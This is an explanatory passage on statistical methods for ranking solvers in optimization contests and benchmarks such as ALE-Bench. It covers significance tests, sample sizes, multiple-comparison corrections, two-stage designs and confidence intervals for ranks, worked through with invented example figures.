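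Neither test shows how the method performs in a close contest, because both found very large differences. The confidence intervals imply a gap of about one standard deviation in the first test and more than two and a half in the second. Campelo and Takahashi consider differences under 0.1 standard deviations very minor. That is reasonable for someone choosing an algorithm, but the invented 0.5% gap is that small and could decide a prize.

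The method also needs many repeated runs, about 2,200 for the 34 instances in the first test. That is enough to run both algorithms once on about 1,100 instances, and a contest organiser with a generator would do better to use the runs that way. Campelo and Takahashi also note that the method handles only two algorithms, fixes the number of instances in advance even if an early result is overwhelming, and compares only averages or medians.

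### Seven wins in ten instances

An analyst can also count wins instead of averaging the differences. Chiarandini's university lecture slides, *Methods for Experimental Analysis*, discuss a competition in which one algorithm beats another on seven of ten instances. If each were equally likely to win any instance, the first would still have a 17.2% chance of winning at least seven. For 95% confidence, it would need nine wins out of ten, or 15 out of 20.

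This calculation is a *sign test*, which counts how often each solver wins, regardless of margin. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the wins. The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error.

The three tests can give different results for the same seven wins. The table lists three invented sets of differences between solver A and solver B, as percentages of the mean score. The last three columns give each test's *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the test's assumption of no difference were true. All the p-values are two-sided, so the sign test's 17.2% doubles to 0.34.

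| A minus B on ten instances | Average | Sign test | Wilcoxon | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3, +4, +5, +6, +7, +8, +9, +10 | +4.3 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| +1, +2, +3, +4, +5, +6, +7, −8, −9, −10 | +0.1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| −1, −2, −50, +4, +5, +6, +7, +8, +9, +10 | −0.4 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

In the first row, A wins by large margins and loses by small ones, which the sign test cannot detect. In the last row, a single loss of 50 puts A behind on average. The Wilcoxon test still leans towards A because it ranks the differences by size, and the loss of 50 would still be the largest of the ten if it were only 11.

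A contest that adds up points ranks solvers by their mean, and only the t-test directly tests whether the mean difference is zero. This also holds when the points are relative scores or ranks, as long as the analyst takes differences between those points. The sign test instead tests whether one solver wins more than half of the instances. In the running example, B wins only 54% of the instances if the differences follow a bell curve.

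Sources disagree about what the Wilcoxon test measures. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) describes it as formally a test of the median difference, which also tests the mean if the differences are symmetric. *The robusTest package* (2022), which introduces a set of statistical programs, disputes that it is properly calibrated even as a test of the median. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning programs, also warns that the test's error rate is wrong when the differences are not symmetric.

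Urbano measured the consequences by simulation. He drew 100,000 samples of each size from a skewed distribution with a mean of exactly zero, so every significant result was a false positive. A correct test at the 5% level would give a significant result in 5% of the samples.

| Sample size | t-test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

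The Wilcoxon test gets worse with more data here because it increasingly detects the asymmetry. Many textbooks still recommend it whenever data do not follow a bell curve. Urbano's examples come from search engines, where skewed differences are common. Optimization scores may be less skewed, but with thousands of hidden instances, even moderate asymmetry can distort the test's result.

When the t-test's assumptions fail, Campelo and Takahashi suggest multiplying the number of instances by 1.16 for the Wilcoxon test or 1.57 for the sign test, which would raise the 785 instances in the invented example to about 910 or 1,230. They note that the Wilcoxon test needs symmetry, and that with severe skew the sign test may be the only one that keeps its stated error rate. But switching to the sign test means comparing the programs by number of wins instead of mean score.

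### Few or skewed instances

The differences need not follow a bell curve if the sample is large enough, but in a small hidden set the normal approximation can fail for two reasons.

One problem with using few instances is that they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The t-test corrects for this with a larger multiplier. If an analyst with five instances uses 1.96 instead of 2.78, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 88% of the time, even when the differences are normally distributed. With 30 instances, the uncorrected interval contains the true mean 94% of the time.

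The correction does not help with the other reason, skewed differences. In Urbano's simulations, the t-test worked well with mild skew, but in the most extreme case its false-positive rate was about 10% at 50 instances and fell back to near 5% by 500. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn more broadly that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow for small tests of language models. They accept the approximation for thousands of questions and advise against it below a few hundred. Their threshold may not apply to optimization scores, which can take many values, so the approximation could be more or less accurate for them.

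Rare failures can produce more skew than Urbano's most extreme case, which had a skewness of 5, where 0 means the differences are symmetric. For the invented solver above, which fails on one instance in a hundred and scores zero there, the skewness would be about 7. A set of 50 instances has a 60% chance of containing no failures, and the analyst would then get an interval that is too narrow and too favourable to this solver.

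Campelo and Takahashi recommend checking the average with a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws instances from the test with replacement, as many as the test contains, and averages their paired differences. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how the average varies. If the distribution of these averages is clearly lopsided, the analyst shouldn't rely on the normal approximation. However, a bootstrap only reuses instances from the test, so it cannot reveal a kind of failure that occurs in none of them.

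### Power calculated after the result

When a comparison finds no significant difference, some analysts check whether the test was too small by calculating its *observed power*, which uses the observed gap in the power formula in place of the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that this adds no information, because the p-value alone determines observed power. In a standard test of this kind, a result exactly at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result has less.

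Observed power can also be misleading. Suppose the observed gap is 0.5% in two tests, one with 100 instances and one with 300, and the standard deviation is 5% in both. Their p-values are 0.32 and 0.08, and their observed power is 17% and 41%. The larger test gives stronger evidence that the solvers differ, because its p-value is lower. Someone looking at observed power could conclude the opposite, reasoning that the larger test had a better chance of finding a significant difference and still didn't find one.

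Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals instead. The interval is about −0.5% to +1.5% for the 100-instance test and about −0.1% to +1.1% for the 300-instance test. Both intervals include zero, so the solvers could be equally good, but the larger test nearly rules out a lead for the solver that came second.

To show that two solvers are practically equal, the organiser must first decide how large a gap is negligible. If the limit is 0.5%, a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −0.5% and +0.5% demonstrates equivalence at the 5% level. With the invented standard deviation, two truly equal solvers need about 860 instances to have an 80% chance of passing this test, slightly more than the 785 needed to detect a 0.5% gap.

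Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid. This is right if the assumed gap does not come from the study's own result. For example, a reader of a finished contest can reasonably calculate that 100 instances had only a 17% chance of detecting a 0.5% gap, since this describes the test's design. The confidence interval is still the better guide to which gaps remain plausible once the scores are in.

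## Choosing the size of a hidden set within a compute budget

For one pair of solvers, the invented running example needs 785 instances. A contest has many pairs, and each extra instance costs one run for every entrant. An organiser can fit the test to the available machines by taking these steps in order:

1. State the smallest gap that matters. A delivery company might replace its route planner only for a saving of 0.5%, and a contest organiser can check how far apart the prize winners finished in earlier contests.
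2. Take the standard deviation of the paired differences from the pilot, using one of the larger values if it varies between pairs.
3. Decide which comparisons must hold, such as one pair, one entrant against the rest, or every pair among the leaders.
4. Compute the number of instances.
5. Price the test by multiplying entrants, instances and seconds per run. If the price is too high, accept a larger gap or give only the leaders the full number of instances.
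6. Fix the rules for stopping and for ties before any solver runs on the hidden set.

### Comparisons among many entrants

If an analyst tests all 45 pairs among ten equally good solvers at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the *familywise error rate*, is more than 60%. Campelo and Wanner give 40% for the ten pairs among five algorithms, assuming that the tests are independent. Tests that share a solver are not independent, and the true figure for five equally good solvers is closer to 29%, still far above 5%.

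The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, each test uses a level of 0.05/45, or about 0.11%, which raises the z value for significance from 1.96 to 3.26. The sample-size formula then gives about 1,680 instances. The table shows how this number depends on what the organiser wants to demonstrate, using the invented gap of 0.5% and standard deviation of 5%.

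| Comparisons that must hold | Number of tests | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 785 |
| One chosen entrant against nine others | 9 | 1,310 |
| All pairs among ten entrants | 45 | 1,680 |
| All pairs among 1,000 entrants | 499,500 | 3,800 |

The number of instances needed grows slowly with the number of tests because the z value also grows slowly. Going from 45 tests to half a million raises the z value only from 3.26 to 5.33.

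Campelo and Wanner recommend comparing everything with one reference program where possible, because this needs fewer tests. The organiser must choose the reference before seeing the scores, so it could be last year's winning program or an AI system under evaluation. This year's winner is known only from the scores, so a claim that it is better than the runner-up needs the correction for all pairs.

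The 80% power in the table applies to each pair separately. If ten entrants are spaced exactly 0.5% apart, 1,680 instances give an 80% chance of separating any given pair of neighbours, but only about a 10% chance of separating all nine neighbouring pairs. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,800 instances. An organiser who only wants a 95% chance that the best of ten entrants finishes first needs about 585 instances, if the other nine are all at least 0.5% worse.

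Campelo and Wanner argue that analysts can compare pairs of programs without first finding a difference in a single test of all the programs, a step many textbooks require. Corrected pairwise tests already control the error rate, and the smallest relevant gap is much easier to state for two programs than for the whole group.

### Holm's procedure

*Holm's procedure* keeps the same familywise error rate as the Bonferroni correction but detects more differences. The analyst sorts the K p-values, one per comparison, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no higher than 0.05/K, the next no higher than 0.05/(K − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that comparison and all later ones as undecided. The limits loosen because each comparison that passes is presumably a real difference, leaving fewer that could produce a false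 positive.

Campelo and Wanner's formula and results table are a better guide to implementing their procedure than their prose. The prose describes the limits as increasingly strict, and under its wording a later success could override an earlier failure.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the same limit as Bonferroni. An organiser who wants at least 80% power for every comparison therefore needs just as many instances, although using Holm's procedure in the analysis will still detect more differences. Campelo and Wanner suggest planning for 80% power on average instead. Their algorithm starts with a few instances, calculates the power at each of the K limits, and adds one instance at a time until the average reaches the target. For the 45 pairs in the invented example, this gives about 1,480 instances instead of 1,680. The weakest comparison does not lose much power. In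 an example with an average target of 90%, it still had about 85%.

### A case study with 21 variants

Campelo and Wanner applied the method to the same simulated annealing program for scheduling that Campelo and Takahashi had used. To find out which of its six kinds of changes matter, they removed one or two at a time and compared each of the 21 resulting variants with the full program.

One experiment needed 57 instances to detect differences of half a standard deviation with an average power of 80%. A single comparison would have needed 34, and a plan using the Bonferroni correction about 65. The experiment used only 57 of the 200 available instances, partly to keep some untouched for testing later improvements.

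Twelve variants were significantly worse than the full program. The six that lacked a kind of change called the task move produced schedules 54% to 79% longer on average, while schedules from the other six were 2% to 6% longer. The twelfth-smallest p-value was 0.003, below its Holm limit of 0.005 but above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0024. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 14 variants would have counted as worse.

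For three of the other kinds of changes, removing any one or two had no significant effect. Campelo and Wanner then retested these six variants, and a seventh that lacked all three kinds, on all 200 instances. This gave an average power of about 85% to detect differences of a quarter of a standard deviation. None of the seven differed significantly from the full program, and they concluded that any remaining effect was probably very small.

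That is a reasonable basis for simplifying a program, but some of the confidence intervals extended 2.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. Such intervals would be too wide to rank the programs in a contest where 0.5% decides a prize. The 200 instances also included the 57 on which these six variants had already looked harmless, so the second test was not fully independent of the first.

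### The price of one large test

Suppose the organiser rounds 1,680 up to 2,000 instances, and each of 1,000 entries runs for two seconds per instance. The total is 4 million seconds, or about 46 days on one processor core. A hundred cores would finish in about 11 hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents per core-hour, the test costs about $110, so the wait for results may matter more than the money.

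The compute needed rises quickly with a longer time limit or a smaller gap. A ten-second limit, the longest that Imajuku and colleagues report for AHC problems, raises the total to about 231 CPU-days. Reducing the gap from 0.5% to 0.1% raises the number of instances 25-fold, from 1,680 to 42,000, which would take about 970 CPU-days for 1,000 entrants at two seconds per instance. The provisional test can also take more compute than the final one. If each of the 1,000 entrants submits 50 times (an invented figure) and each submission runs on 100 instances at two seconds each, the provisional test takes about 116 CPU-days.

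A shorter time limit would allow more instances within the same compute budget. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown examined this choice in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, using the ten finalists of the 2007 SAT competition. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and the finalists had up to 5,000 seconds for each of 234 formulas. They split the formulas in half at random, reduced the time limit or the number of formulas in one half, and checked how often two solvers ranked in the opposite order there from their order in the other half.

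They concluded that an organiser with a tenth of the computing budget should shorten the time limit instead of dropping formulas. Limits of around 300 seconds were enough to pick one very good solver, but ranking all ten accurately required long limits.

This advice does not directly apply to optimization contests, where a solver earns points for the quality of its answer when time runs out. A shorter time limit favours programs that improve quickly at the start, so the organiser would be measuring a different skill.

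### Giving the leaders more instances

Most of the computing time in a single large test goes to entrants who have no chance of winning. A two-stage design runs every program on a small set, then runs only the leaders on a large set of new instances. The table compares three designs for 1,000 entrants and two seconds per run, again using the invented standard deviation of 5%.

| Design | CPU-days | Standard error between two leaders |
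|---|---|---|
| Everyone on 2,000 instances | 46 | 0.11% |
| Everyone on 200, then the top 50 on 1,800 new ones | 6.7 | 0.12% |
| Everyone on 200, then the top 50 on 36,000 new ones | 46 | 0.03% |

The two-stage design can match the precision of the large test with about a seventh of the compute. For the same compute, it reduces the smallest gap that one planned comparison can detect with 80% power from 0.31% to 0.07%.

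The final ranking of the leaders should depend only on the new instances. Some of the 50 programs qualified partly through luck, and including their first-stage scores would bias the final ranking in their favor. In the two-stage design that uses less compute, leaving out the first 200 instances raises the standard error by only about 5%.

The main risk is eliminating the best solver in the first stage. It can miss the top 50 only if it finishes behind at least one entrant whose true rank is 51st or lower. An entrant that is truly 1% worse has about a 0.2% chance of outscoring the best solver on 200 instances. The risk is much greater if the entrants are closer in quality or if only ten advance. Entrants near the cut may also miss the final by chance, so the organiser could instead advance everyone within a stated margin of the leader.

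The size of the first stage should depend on how much the ranking changes from instance to instance. Hutter and colleagues took 1,000 versions of a solver that differed only in their settings, picked the best on a small sample of instances, and tested it on others. They measured solving time for six combinations of solver and instance type. Ten instances worked well where the versions ranked similarly on every instance. For a mixed collection that ranged from warehouse location to aircraft landing, even the version picked using 70 instances was worse than the default settings.

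### Racing and repeated testing

*Racing methods* extend the two-stage idea to many stages. They run all candidates on a few instances, drop those that are significantly worse than the others, and run the rest on more instances. They repeat this until one candidate remains or the budget runs out. Weak candidates are dropped early, so most of the computing time goes to comparing candidates that perform similarly. Hutter and colleagues describe racing as a way to choose reliably among a fixed set of designs with as few instances as possible.

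Testing after every batch creates another multiple-comparison problem. If two solvers are equally good and an organiser tests for a difference at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% over five tests and about 19% over ten. An organiser who keeps adding instances and testing will eventually find a significant difference between two equally good solvers.

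One correction, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses a stricter limit at every look. With five planned looks, the average difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The invented example needs about 965 instances instead of 785 if the test never stops early, but a large gap between the programs usually ends the test much sooner.

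A race among several entrants has to correct for both the number of looks and the number of pairs. The simplest method is to divide 5% by the product of the two. With 45 pairs and five looks, this means 225 tests and at most about 2,050 instances in the invented example. Someone tuning a program may accept a looser rule because wrongly dropping one of many similar versions does little harm, whereas in a contest the same mistake removes a person who may have deserved a prize.

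An organiser may also want to enlarge the hidden set if the pilot underestimated the spread. This does little harm if the decision depends only on the measured standard deviation and not on which program is ahead. For example, if the standard deviation after 300 instances is 6% instead of the hypothetical 5%, the number of instances needed for one pair rises from 785 to about 1,130. A rule announced in advance could allow this adjustment once.

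Exact ties are rare when totals run into the millions, but leaders often finish too close to separate statistically. The simplest rule is to award the prize to the highest total anyway. An organiser who prefers shared prizes has to define them carefully, because A may be significantly better than C while B is indistinguishable from both. One rule that avoids this problem is to share first place among the leader and everyone who is not significantly worse than the leader. The organiser could also run the close entrants on one extra batch of hidden instances of fixed size.

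### Adaptive numbers of runs

Eftimov and Korošec (2025) proposed a method that automatically chooses the number of repeated runs on one instance. They tested it on 5,748,000 optimizer runs on standard numerical test functions and reported that it found the right number in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the optimizer, and saved about half of the runs.

Their method starts with a few runs, sets outliers aside and measures the skewness of the remaining results. It stops if these are symmetric enough around their mean. Otherwise it adds runs and checks again.

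Symmetry is a weak sign that an average is precise. The results of a very noisy optimizer can be symmetric, and the method may then stop while the standard error of the average is still large. Skewness is also hard to estimate from few runs. For bell-shaped results, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.34 with 50 runs, while the stopping thresholds in later work on this method lie between 0.05 and 0.20. Chance therefore strongly affects when the method stops.

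In that later work, *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov (2026) point out that an analyst can recognise a wrong estimate only after completing all the runs that the method was supposed to avoid. They therefore trained classifiers to predict from the results so far whether an estimate was reliable.

The data came from 132,000 runs, with 11 optimizers from the Nevergrad software library running 50 times on each of 240 problem instances. Combining the optimizers with three ways of removing outliers and four skewness thresholds gave 132 configurations, each with its own classifiers. Gjorgjieva and her co-authors considered a classifier usable if it caught more than 80% of the wrong estimates and had an F1 score above 0.70 for the correct ones. (F1 combines the share of correct estimates that the classifier recognises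 with the share of its "correct" labels that are right.)

Only 64 of the 132 configurations had a usable classifier. For some optimizers, 8 of the 12 configurations had one, but for one optimizer only 1 did. Only 9 of the 132 configurations had a classifier with a higher F1 score than calling every estimate reliable, although that shortcut catches no wrong estimates. The count of 64 is probably somewhat optimistic, because Gjorgjieva and colleagues tried five types of classifier per configuration and counted a success if any of them passed on the test data.

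These methods are of limited use to contest organisers because they are for choosing how many times to repeat a run on one instance, and an organiser with an instance generator usually gains more from a new instance. A more direct approach is to add instances until the standard error of the mean paired difference falls below a chosen limit.

### ALE-Bench's full and lite versions

ALE-Bench, the benchmark of past AHC problems, has a full version and a lite version that takes less compute. The full version has 40 problems with 50 public instances each, and the lite version has 10 problems with 5 each. In both, an AI system can test its programs on the public instances as often as it likes within the time limit, then submits one program for a single evaluation on private instances.

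For the private evaluation, the full version uses all the original contest's instances. The lite version does the same for short contests, but uses only the first 10% of instances for long contests, which account for five of its ten problems.

Using a tenth of the instances multiplies the standard error by √10, or about 3.2. For a long contest with 3,000 private instances and the hypothetical standard deviation of 5%, the standard error is 0.09% on the full set and 0.29% on the first 300 instances. The smallest gap that the test detects with 80% power rises from 0.26% to 0.81%. At two seconds per run, evaluating one program on a single core takes 10 minutes instead of 100.

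Imajuku and colleagues intend the full version for accurate comparisons with humans and the lite version for comparing AI agents. This division makes sense as long as the agents' programs are far apart in score. The team also recomputes the human ranking on the reduced set, which compares humans and AI systems on the same instances but makes the humans' ranks less certain too.

Reducing the number of public instances makes it harder for an agent to choose between its own programs. If two programs had a true gap of 0.5%, the agent would pick the better one 76% of the time with 50 instances and 59% of the time with 5, again using the invented standard deviation. Agents can avoid this limit by generating more instances themselves, which ALE-Bench allows.

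### Stratified instances

An organiser can sometimes get more precision from the same number of instances by controlling their mix. Suppose a generator produces small and large maps with equal probability. A random set of 100 might contain 42 large maps or 58. *Stratified sampling* fixes the number of large maps at 50 and draws maps at random within each size group.

Stratifying by map size helps only if the gap between the solvers varies with size. If large maps are equally harder for all solvers, the paired differences have already removed that effect. In a hypothetical case, solver B scores 3.5% more than A on large maps and 2.5% less on small ones, so it leads by 0.5% on average. The gap in each group is 3 percentage points from this average, which contributes 3² = 9 to the total variance of 25. Stratification removes that 9, leaving 16, so the number of instances needed to compare one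 pair falls from 785 to about 500.

Each group's share of the hidden set should match the generator's announced distribution. If an organiser uses more large maps, perhaps because their results vary more, the final average has to weight each group by its original share. Otherwise the ranking reflects a different mix of maps from the one contestants prepared for. Analysts also have to calculate the variance within each group, because the ordinary formula includes the variance between groups, which stratification removes.

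### Publishing scores for each instance

A contest with 1,000 entrants and 2,000 instances produces 2 million scores, which fit in a text file of about 12 megabytes and are easy to publish. Readers can use them to calculate paired standard errors, which can't be calculated from totals alone. They can also check whether a few instances decided the result, or recalculate relative scores after adding another solver.

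For each run, the file should list the seed, the instance's stage, the raw score, the running time and any failure. It should come with the exact version of the generator so that others can reproduce the inputs. The organiser should publish the file only after the final results are complete, because the seeds can't be used as a hidden set once they are public. Any later test of the same problem will need new seeds.

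## Putting a confidence interval on a rank

A final ranking gives each entrant a single place, but another draw of instances might have produced a different order. If the organiser publishes the score on each instance, an analyst can estimate a range of plausible places for each entrant. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the instances with replacement and ranks the entrants again on each sample. It is easy to run, but its intervals can be too narrow when several entrants are almost equally good. Intervals built from pairwise comparisons avoid that problem.

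### Resampling the contest

Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, apply the bootstrap to contests between solvers. An analyst can do the same with these steps:

1. Arrange the scores in a table with one row per instance and one column per entrant.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table has as many rows as the original. Some instances will appear several times and others not at all.
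3. Compute every entrant's total on the new table under the contest's own scoring rule, and rank the entrants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. For each entrant, sort the resulting ranks and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% *percentile interval* for the entrant's rank.
6. For each pair of entrants, record the share of resamples in which the first finishes ahead of the second. This is the pair's *win share*.

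Resampling doesn't require running any solver again. For 1,000 entrants and 2,000 instances, 10,000 resamples take about 20 billion additions, which a laptop can do in under a minute. Fawcett and colleagues use 10,000 resamples, so a share of resamples near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. More resamples would reduce this error but add no information about the solvers.

Drawing whole rows keeps the scores paired. Drawing a separate set of instances for each solver would lose that pairing. In the running example, where each solver's scores have an invented standard deviation of 20%, this would reduce the win share for a 0.5% lead on 50 instances from 76% to about 55%. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, warn that drawing whole rows can mislead when the columns are only weakly related, as in some genetic data.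 Solvers' scores on the same instance are usually strongly related, so the warning rarely applies to contests.

If each solver ran several times per instance, a row should contain the average of those runs. Fawcett and colleagues draw individual runs, which is equivalent only when every instance has one run.

Scores relative to the best entrant on each instance need to be computed only once, before resampling, because every resample includes all the entrants. A rule about the total score, such as AHC006's rule that one failure makes the total zero, has to be applied again in each resample.

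### Three entrants and five instances

The following table adds solver C to the invented contest between A and B. C is a slightly weaker version of B's program, so its scores rise and fall with B's.

| Instance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 20,100 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 22,100 | 21,800 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 17,100 | 16,600 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 20,100 | 19,900 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 21,100 | 20,700 |
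| Total | 100,000 | 100,500 | 99,000 |

Suppose the first resample consists of instances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A scores 99,000, B 97,500 and C 95,600, so A ranks first. If the second consists of instances 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, A scores 101,000, B 103,500 and C 102,400, so A ranks last.

With five instances there are only 5^5 = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, so a computer can list them all. B beats A whenever instances 1 and 5 together appear at least as often as instances 3 and 4 together, which happens in 1,843 sequences, or 59%. C never beats B, because it scores less than B on every instance. The full results are:

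| Entrant | First | Second | Third | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 59% | 41% | 0% | 1–2 |
| A | 41% | 27% | 32% | 1–3 |
| C | 0% | 32% | 68% | 2–3 |

Program A finished second in the contest, but second is its least common rank in the resamples. Its scores are weakly correlated with those of the other two programs, so it tends to finish either ahead of both or behind both.

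### What a win share means

In the running example, suppose that B leads A by 0.5% on 50 instances and that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5% (both figures are invented). The standard error is 0.71%, so the lead is 0.71 standard errors, and B wins about 76% of the resamples. The two-sided p-value is about 0.48, which means that two equally good solvers would finish at least this far apart in almost half of all contests. The resampling result therefore doesn't justify concluding that B has a 76% probability of being better.

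The share of resamples that B loses, 24%, is approximately the one-sided p-value, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.48. A program must therefore win at least 95% of resamples to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and at least 97.5% in a two-sided test.

A win share of 76% is little evidence that the leading solver is better, because the leader of a contest between two exactly equal solvers typically gets about the same. One of them will still finish ahead by luck, and it will also win most of the resamples because they are drawn from the observed scores. In a reasonably large contest, its win share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, with an average of 75%.

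Turning a win share into a probability that B is better requires an assumption about how likely different gaps were before the contest. If every gap, however large, is assumed equally likely, the probability equals the win share. Assuming instead that true gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5% gives a probability of 66%. Close competitors at the top of a ranking are more likely to differ by small amounts than large ones, so the win share will usually overstate the probability that the leader is better.

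The 76% win share also means something different from the 76% in the earlier table of sample sizes. The table's 76% was the chance that B finishes ahead on 50 instances if its true lead is 0.5%. Here 0.5% is only the observed lead, and the true lead could be negative.

### Why the bootstrap struggles with near-ties

A small change in an average score produces a small change in the score's bootstrap distribution, but it can move an entrant down ten places in the ranking if ten others have almost the same score.

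Resampling also adds new random error to the error already in the results. Hall and Miller illustrate this with five equally good competitors. Over many repeated contests, each one's rank would average 3, with a variance of 2. If one of them finishes one standard error above the other four by chance, its rank in the resamples averages 1.95, with a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap thus ranks the lucky competitor too high and understates the uncertainty in its rank.

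*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting intervals can miss the true rank too often. Suppose all entrants are equally good, and so share first place, and the analyst wants a one-sided 95% interval for the best rank an entrant could plausibly have. This interval includes first place only if the entrant wins at least 5% of the resamples. With two entrants, the interval includes first place 95% of the time. With more, an unlucky entrant has to overtake the luckiest of the others to win a resample, so the interval includes first place less than 95% of the time. For ten entrants with bell-shaped errors of equal size, an inequality in the proof implies that the interval includes the true rank less than 77% of the time. This probability falls towards zero as the number of entrants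 grows.

Nearly equal true means cause the same problem as exactly equal ones, which different programs almost never have. Hall and Miller point out that the size of the gap matters relative to the standard error. In the running example, a gap of 0.5% is close to a tie with 50 instances, where the standard error is 0.71%, but not with 5,000, where it is 0.07%. If the true means of ten entrants differ by much less than the standard error, the percentile interval for the best entrant will exclude its true rank of 1 about as often as if all ten were equal.

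One remedy is to draw fewer instances in each resample than the contest had, which makes the resampled ranks vary more. Hall and Miller tried this on a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. Ordinary resampling gave intervals that averaged more than 14 places, and resamples about a third of the original size made them 58% longer. The right resample size is hard to choose, however. Hall and Miller propose a method for choosing it, but the method works reliably only if every true gap is either clearly larger or clearly smaller than the noise, and the gaps between contest leaders often fall in between.

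### Rank intervals from pairwise differences

Mogstad and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution of ranks altogether. An entrant's true rank depends only on how many others are better, so they first test which others are better or worse and then count. The method has four steps:

1. For every pair of entrants, compute the average paired difference and its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals together contain their true values with 95% confidence.
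3. For each entrant, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. A difference is significant if its interval excludes zero.
4. The entrant's best plausible rank is one plus the number who are significantly better. Its worst plausible rank is the number of entrants minus the number who are significantly worse.

If all the intervals contain the true differences, every comparison counted in step 3 is correct, and every rank interval contains the true rank. This happens at least 95% of the time, even if some entrants are tied, because an average difference, unlike a rank, does not jump at zero.

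With only five instances, the simplest way to carry out step 2 is a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. It raises the t-test's multiplier from 2.78 to 3.96. The invented table then gives:

| Pair | Average difference | Standard error | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +100 | 447 | −1,671 to +1,871 |
| A minus C | +200 | 474 | −1,679 to +2,079 |
| B minus C | +300 | 71 | +20 to +580 |

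Only the last interval excludes zero. B is significantly better than C and not significantly worse than any entrant, so its rank is 1 or 2. C's rank is 2 or 3, and A's could be anything from 1 to 3. These happen to match the bootstrap intervals. The rank intervals of B and C overlap at 2 even though B is significantly better than C, so overlapping rank intervals aren't evidence of a tie.

Putting an interval around each entrant's own average score and checking which ones overlap is simpler, but it ignores the pairing. In the invented table, all three of these intervals overlap heavily, so every entrant's rank would be 1–3. Mogstad and colleagues found in simulations that this approach generally gives much wider rank intervals than theirs, even without strongly paired data.

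For larger contests, the free R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) finds the multiplier by simulating random errors with the same variances and correlations as the entrants' averages. In each simulation, it divides the error in every pairwise difference by that difference's standard error and keeps the largest result. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these maxima. For ten entrants whose paired differences all have the same spread, it is about 3.16, slightly less than the 3.26 from the Bonferroni correction. The package can also repeat the test after setting aside the pairs already separated, which sometimes separates a few more.

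To rank one entrant chosen in advance, such as an AI system, an analyst needs only the comparisons that involve it. The multiplier is then smaller and the interval can be narrower, but the 95% confidence applies only to that entrant's rank.

The next table shows how these intervals shrink with more instances. It uses ten hypothetical entrants whose observed averages are exactly 0.5% apart, and the same invented standard deviation of 5% as before.

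| Instances | Gap needed to separate a pair | Interval for the entrant in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58% | 2–8 |
| 785 | 0.56% | 4–6 |
| 2,000 | 0.35% | 5 |

With 100 instances, the method can rule out little more than first place and the last two places for the fifth entrant.

### What resampling cannot repair

The bootstrap uses the instances in the table in place of all the instances that the generator could produce. *Random Factors in IOI 2005 Test Case Scoring* (Cormack, 2006) states this assumption in an analysis of a programming olympiad for school students. Each test case in its imaginary population gives every student the same score as one of the real cases, and the proportions match those in the real set. If the hidden set is too small or unusual, the resamples will be unusual in the same way.

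With few instances, the bootstrap also underestimates the spread. For five instances and bell-shaped differences, a 95% percentile interval for the average difference contains the true value only about 85% of the time. In the comparison of B and C, B scored higher on all five instances, so it wins every resample and the bootstrap's p-value is zero. Yet if each solver were equally likely to win any instance, B would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. The pairwise method is more cautious, but with so little data it depends on the differences following a bell curve. If they do not, its conclusion that B is better than C may be wrong.

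*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that is valid for any sample size, but only for data in which every observation counts for one competitor, as in an opinion poll. It would suit a contest that ranked programs by the number of instances on which they had the single best score. To compare two programs, the analyst looks only at the instances that one of them won. If the two are equally likely to win, each of these instances is like a fair coin toss, so the analyst can calculate exact probabilities. In a survey of voters in Melbourne, this method placed the Green Party fourth, while bootstrap methods gave a range from third to seventh, which shows that the bootstrap can be too cautious as well as too confident. The method doesn't suit a contest that adds up points, because it ignores the size of the differences.

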